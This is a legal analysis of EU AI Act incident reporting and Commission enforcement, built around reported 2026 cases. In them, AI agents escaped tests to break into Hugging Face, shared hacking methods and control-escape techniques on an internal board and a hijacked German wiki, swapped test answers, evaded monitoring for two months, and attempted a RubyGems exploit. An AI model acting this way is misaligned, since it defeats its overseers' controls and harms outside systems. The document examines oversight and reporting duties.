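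The word "indirectly" matters more for cyber-attacks, because a human attacker often comes between the model and the harm. If a criminal uses a model to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result, the model has at least indirectly led to the death.

"Irreversible" is harder to apply. If attackers used a model to cut off a region's electricity for ten days, the disruption would be serious, but the provider could argue that it was not irreversible because the power came back. The attack would still be reportable if somebody died or suffered serious harm, which is likely in a blackout that long, but an attack that caused a shorter blackout might not be reportable.

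The Commission has given model providers little help with these questions. Its draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers high-risk systems and expressly leaves out the duty in Article 55. The Commission has published a template for reports about models and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, has made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

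### The Code's deadlines

"Without undue delay" is not a number of days. Measure 9.3 of the Code sets deadlines and adds a kind of incident that is not in Article 3(49), the "serious cybersecurity breach":

| What the model's involvement led to | Serious incident under Article 3(49)? | First report due under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
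| Serious cybersecurity breach | Only if it also causes one of the listed harms | 5 days |
| Death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes | 15 days |

The 2-, 10- and 15-day reporting deadlines match those for high-risk systems in Article 73. The drafters added the five-day category, which includes cyber-attacks and the theft of a model's parameters. A signatory must then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* advises companies facing similar deadlines for high-risk systems to keep their documentation up to date, because they will have little time to prepare it after an incident.

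The reporting period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the attack. OpenAI's agents, for example, shared hacking methods on an improvised message board inside the company's own systems. According to Küsters, the monitoring meant to detect such behaviour missed it, and staff found out roughly two months later because of an unrelated outage. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report late and still meet the deadline. The Code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to look for incidents, including in outside sources such as police and media reports.

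### When is a data theft reportable?

Suppose attackers use a model to copy a manufacturer's designs for a new battery. Nobody is hurt and the factory keeps running. The theft may cost the company hundreds of millions of euros, but it is doubtful that the loss counts as "serious harm to property", since the company still has its designs and machines. The model's provider could therefore argue that the Act does not require it to report the theft.

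If the attackers copy patients' medical records instead, the case for reporting is much stronger, because taking the records breaks EU data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Whether a theft is reportable under the Act may therefore depend on what was in the files. Either theft is reportable under the Code within five days if the breach is serious.

The Code also closes most of the gap for temporary disruption. A signatory that thinks a ten-day blackout was not "irreversible" must still report the attack that caused it as a serious cybersecurity breach, but has five days instead of two to do so.

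This wider duty comes from the Code, which providers sign voluntarily. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for breaking the Act, not for breaking the Code, so a signatory that did not report the battery designs might escape a fine. But it would find it harder to use the Code as evidence that it complies with Article 55. Meta and other companies that have not signed can rely on the narrower definition, and their only deadline is "without undue delay".

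### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

In their October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argue that the attack was reportable under the AI Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. Küsters argues that even this attack probably was not reportable, because of the exemption for testing.

Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so the exemption is a weak defence here. If the next escape involves only an unreleased model, the provider may have no legal duty to report it.

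It is less certain that the type of harm qualifies. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private code, which fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 3(49) covers it only if the attack also breached obligations that protect fundamental rights, for instance by exposing personal data, or if "property" is read broadly.

A signatory would still have to report many escapes from tests, because its commitment to report serious incidents covers a model's whole lifecycle. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify the position through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism, and suggests following the example of aviation, where independent accident investigators deal with test flights as well as certified aircraft. The comparison is good because companies often run their most demanding hacking tests before they release a model.

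OpenAI did report the attack. A Commission official told journalists on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and Arnold and Llerena write that OpenAI revealed its own involvement five days later. If the official is right, OpenAI contacted the Commission by 21 July. This does not show whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline, which depends on when it realised its models were responsible.

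The European Parliament was apparently not told. Brando Benifei, its lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. Article 55 requires providers to report to the AI Office, but not to the Parliament or the public.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

Two other cases show how much depends on what a company itself considers serious. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki for programmers and left about 18,000 messages on it. The agents exchanged answers to test questions and ways to escape their controls, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Researchers made this public on 4 September. Three days later, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report.

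Regnier did not say when the report had arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before confirming the story (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If OpenAI reported the incident only after the researchers had published, it would be difficult for the company to argue that it did so "without undue delay".

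But OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki incident at all. Anyone could edit the site, so the agents may not have broken into anything, and the incident caused no obvious harm of the kind listed in Article 3(49). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* makes a similar point about the Code, whose categories cover security breaches and serious harm. OpenAI had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning that its models did something it had not intended, rather than as a security incident.

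The wiki was still important evidence about cyber risk, because the agents were helping each other get past their restrictions. The Code sets no deadline for reporting this kind of near miss, although one can require a signatory to review its safety framework. An early-warning category for models that evade their controls without doing serious harm would fill this gap. It would have to exclude tests designed to provoke such behaviour, or the AI Office would receive thousands of reports about them.

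In the second case, independent researchers reported on 11 September that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

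Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. It also says OpenAI did not report the wiki, but Regnier confirmed on 7 September that it had. Reuters and AFP quoted Regnier directly, so their version is more reliable. For RubyGems, a narrow reading may be correct if the agents failed to break in, because an attempt that causes no harm is not a serious incident under Article 3(49).

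Outsiders brought both cases to light, which is a reason not to rely only on companies' reports. The European Commission announced in August that the AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and another for firms that build products on general-purpose models. The Office's general complaint tool is for alleged breaches by providers of AI *systems*. A hacked company can use that tool if the attack involved a system the AI Office supervises, but the company has no dedicated channel for complaints about a model.

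### What can the Commission do?

The Commission's main powers over model providers are in Articles 91 to 93 and 101:

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and, if needed, its source code | The information already obtained is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risks. |
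| 93 | Require measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". |
| 93 | Restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it | This is necessary and appropriate. |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. |

Article 93 allows the Commission to require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which contain mostly administrative duties, but the provision granting that power does not mention Article 55. The Commission therefore needs a supporting evaluation, not just a worrying news story, to order a company to add safeguards against hacking.

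The Commission may not need to issue an order, because it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider, accept the provider's commitments to reduce a systemic risk and make them binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this part of the procedure to EU competition law. OpenAI could, for example, promise to keep its hacking tests off the internet and let outsiders check that they are isolated. This would be quicker than litigation, but the effectiveness of the commitments would be limited by how well the Commission understood what could go wrong.

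Article 94 also gives providers procedural rights taken from the EU's law on product safety checks. They normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure against them, but it can act faster in urgent cases.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, and a start-up with €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The fine must be proportionate, so the start-up would be unlikely to pay the full amount.

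The same maximum applies to a company that refuses to provide information, gives misleading answers or denies access to its model. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these cases, 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such limit. With a lower maximum, a company could save money after a cyber-attack by withholding records that prove a more serious breach.

Withdrawal and recall have limited use against cyber-attacks. If the Commission took a model off the EU market, a criminal outside the EU could still use it to attack a European hospital, while the hospital's security staff would lose access. Withdrawal also would not prevent a model from escaping during a test in a California laboratory. These powers are more useful as a threat, since a large company that risks losing its European customers has a strong reason to improve its safeguards everywhere.

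### What has the Commission done so far?

The AI Office first tries informal talks with providers, and keeps its formal powers for cases where those talks are not enough. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice", and said before August that it would continue and probably intensify them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received one and the questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

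The documents were headed "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider for failing to comply. A provider would therefore be unwise to assume that the heading makes answering optional.

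According to an Agence Europe report cited by Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Christoph had instead suggested in May that the Commission question every signatory of the Code at the outset to establish a routine. The Commission's choice was sensible if the signatories were already giving it good answers, but it soon decided that OpenAI and Anthropic were not.

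The Commission's public tone changed first. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier did not announce a decision, and the Commission would have struggled to justify a recall before it had finished collecting information.

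In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents after the AI Office found the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient (Bot Mutiny summarises the article). At this stage, the Commission was asking questions and had not accused either company of a breach, although some headlines called this an investigation.

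The Commission asked further questions in November, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about evidence that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are useful because they cover the companies' general procedures as well as the individual attacks. A company that failed to change its risk assessment after July would have little excuse under Article 55, whatever the legal status of the original tests.

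In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to go further and use the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. The letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their training compute and test results.

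Three months is a short time for a new regulator to reach a decision. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The comparison supports some patience about fines, but less about evaluations, because a company can release several new models in a year.

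### ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

On 10 September a Commission spokesperson said that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA obtained Astra about a week after its release. It obtained Mythos five months after Anthropic's first announcement and more than three months after the company agreed in principle to provide access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

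The delay came despite political pressure. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked Virkkunen to get ENISA access. Anthropic declined an invitation to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA that month, reportedly because of the short notice. Regnier then said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once its enforcement powers started (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

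ENISA appears to have tested the models with access that the companies gave voluntarily. The Next Web presents the tests as an early example of regulators using Article 55 to examine models for themselves, but that article sets duties for providers. Article 92 gives the Commission the power to demand access, and there is no public evidence that the Commission used it here. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how quickly the AI Office could obtain a model from a company that resisted.

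It is also unclear which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If its safeguards were on, a reassuring result would be weak evidence about what an attacker could do after bypassing them.

Even so, ENISA's work could help enforcement. Its staff can judge whether a model would be dangerous to European power companies or hospitals, which matters because a risk is systemic only if it has a significant impact on the Union market. If they found a serious problem, the AI Office could ask the provider about it and then begin a formal evaluation, for which the Commission may appoint outside experts.

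### The Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI

The Commission wants to make this kind of access more regular. In its July 2026 plan, set out on the European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* page, it promises to:

- strengthen Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market
- work with ENISA on a blueprint for secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity purposes
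- set up a secure platform on which organisations in critical sectors can test and use AI
- hold a "Grand Challenge" for companies and researchers who develop AI defences

The plan does not create new legal powers. This matters most for the first promise, because the Commission's powers under Article 92 probably do not cover a model that is still at the research stage. Even with an excellent testing centre, the Commission may therefore depend on companies to provide their unreleased models voluntarily.

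Companies have reasons to cooperate. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber model before the Commission could demand it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* presents the offer as a sign that EU regulators are weak, because they should not have to rely on companies' goodwill. Since August, they no longer have to rely on it for released models, but the criticism still applies to unreleased ones.

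The testing platform is mainly for defenders. A hospital or bank could use it to check whether an AI security tool works before connecting it to real systems. Such testing may prevent more attacks than the AI Office's questions do, because many recent attacks have exploited old weaknesses. However, it does not help the Commission decide whether a provider has met its duties.

### Can the AI Office judge cyber risk itself?

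The published staff numbers vary with what is counted. Agence Europe reports Virkkunen's figures of more than 140 people in the whole AI Office and more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Next Web put the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across that unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, mentions 38 additional people, probably from the same recruitment round.

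If the Safety and Security Chapter applies to about 5 to 15 companies, as its drafters expected, the safety unit's 40 people work out to roughly three to eight per company, and they have to cover all four specified risks. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

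This is probably enough to examine a company's documents critically. A few good security specialists can tell if a provider tested its model with too small a budget, ignored a plausible attacker or changed a risk tier just before a release. They can also compare different companies' answers, which no outsider can do. The AI Office can consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

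Measuring the hacking ability of a leading model is a much bigger job. Models can beat a new test on the first attempt, as happened with Zero Energy at the UK's AI Security Institute, so a regulator with its own tests would have to keep replacing them. There is no public evidence that the AI Office has facilities comparable to the institute's. The Next Web reported in July that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get any access to some leading models.

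The AI Office can use the British institute's results as evidence, but the institute decides which models to test and what to publish, and has no duty to answer the Commission's questions. The Office could also hire outside contractors, though Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. Laboratories also want to hire these people and can usually pay them more.

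The shortage has legal consequences because an order to reduce a systemic risk must be based on an evaluation. If the Commission cannot carry out a convincing one, a provider can challenge the order in court with better data about its own model. The Commission can act more easily on breaches that require no evaluation, such as a late incident report, a misleading answer or a risk assessment that omits a widely known attack. Its first fine, if there is one, is more likely to be for a breach of this kind than for a model's hacking capabilities.
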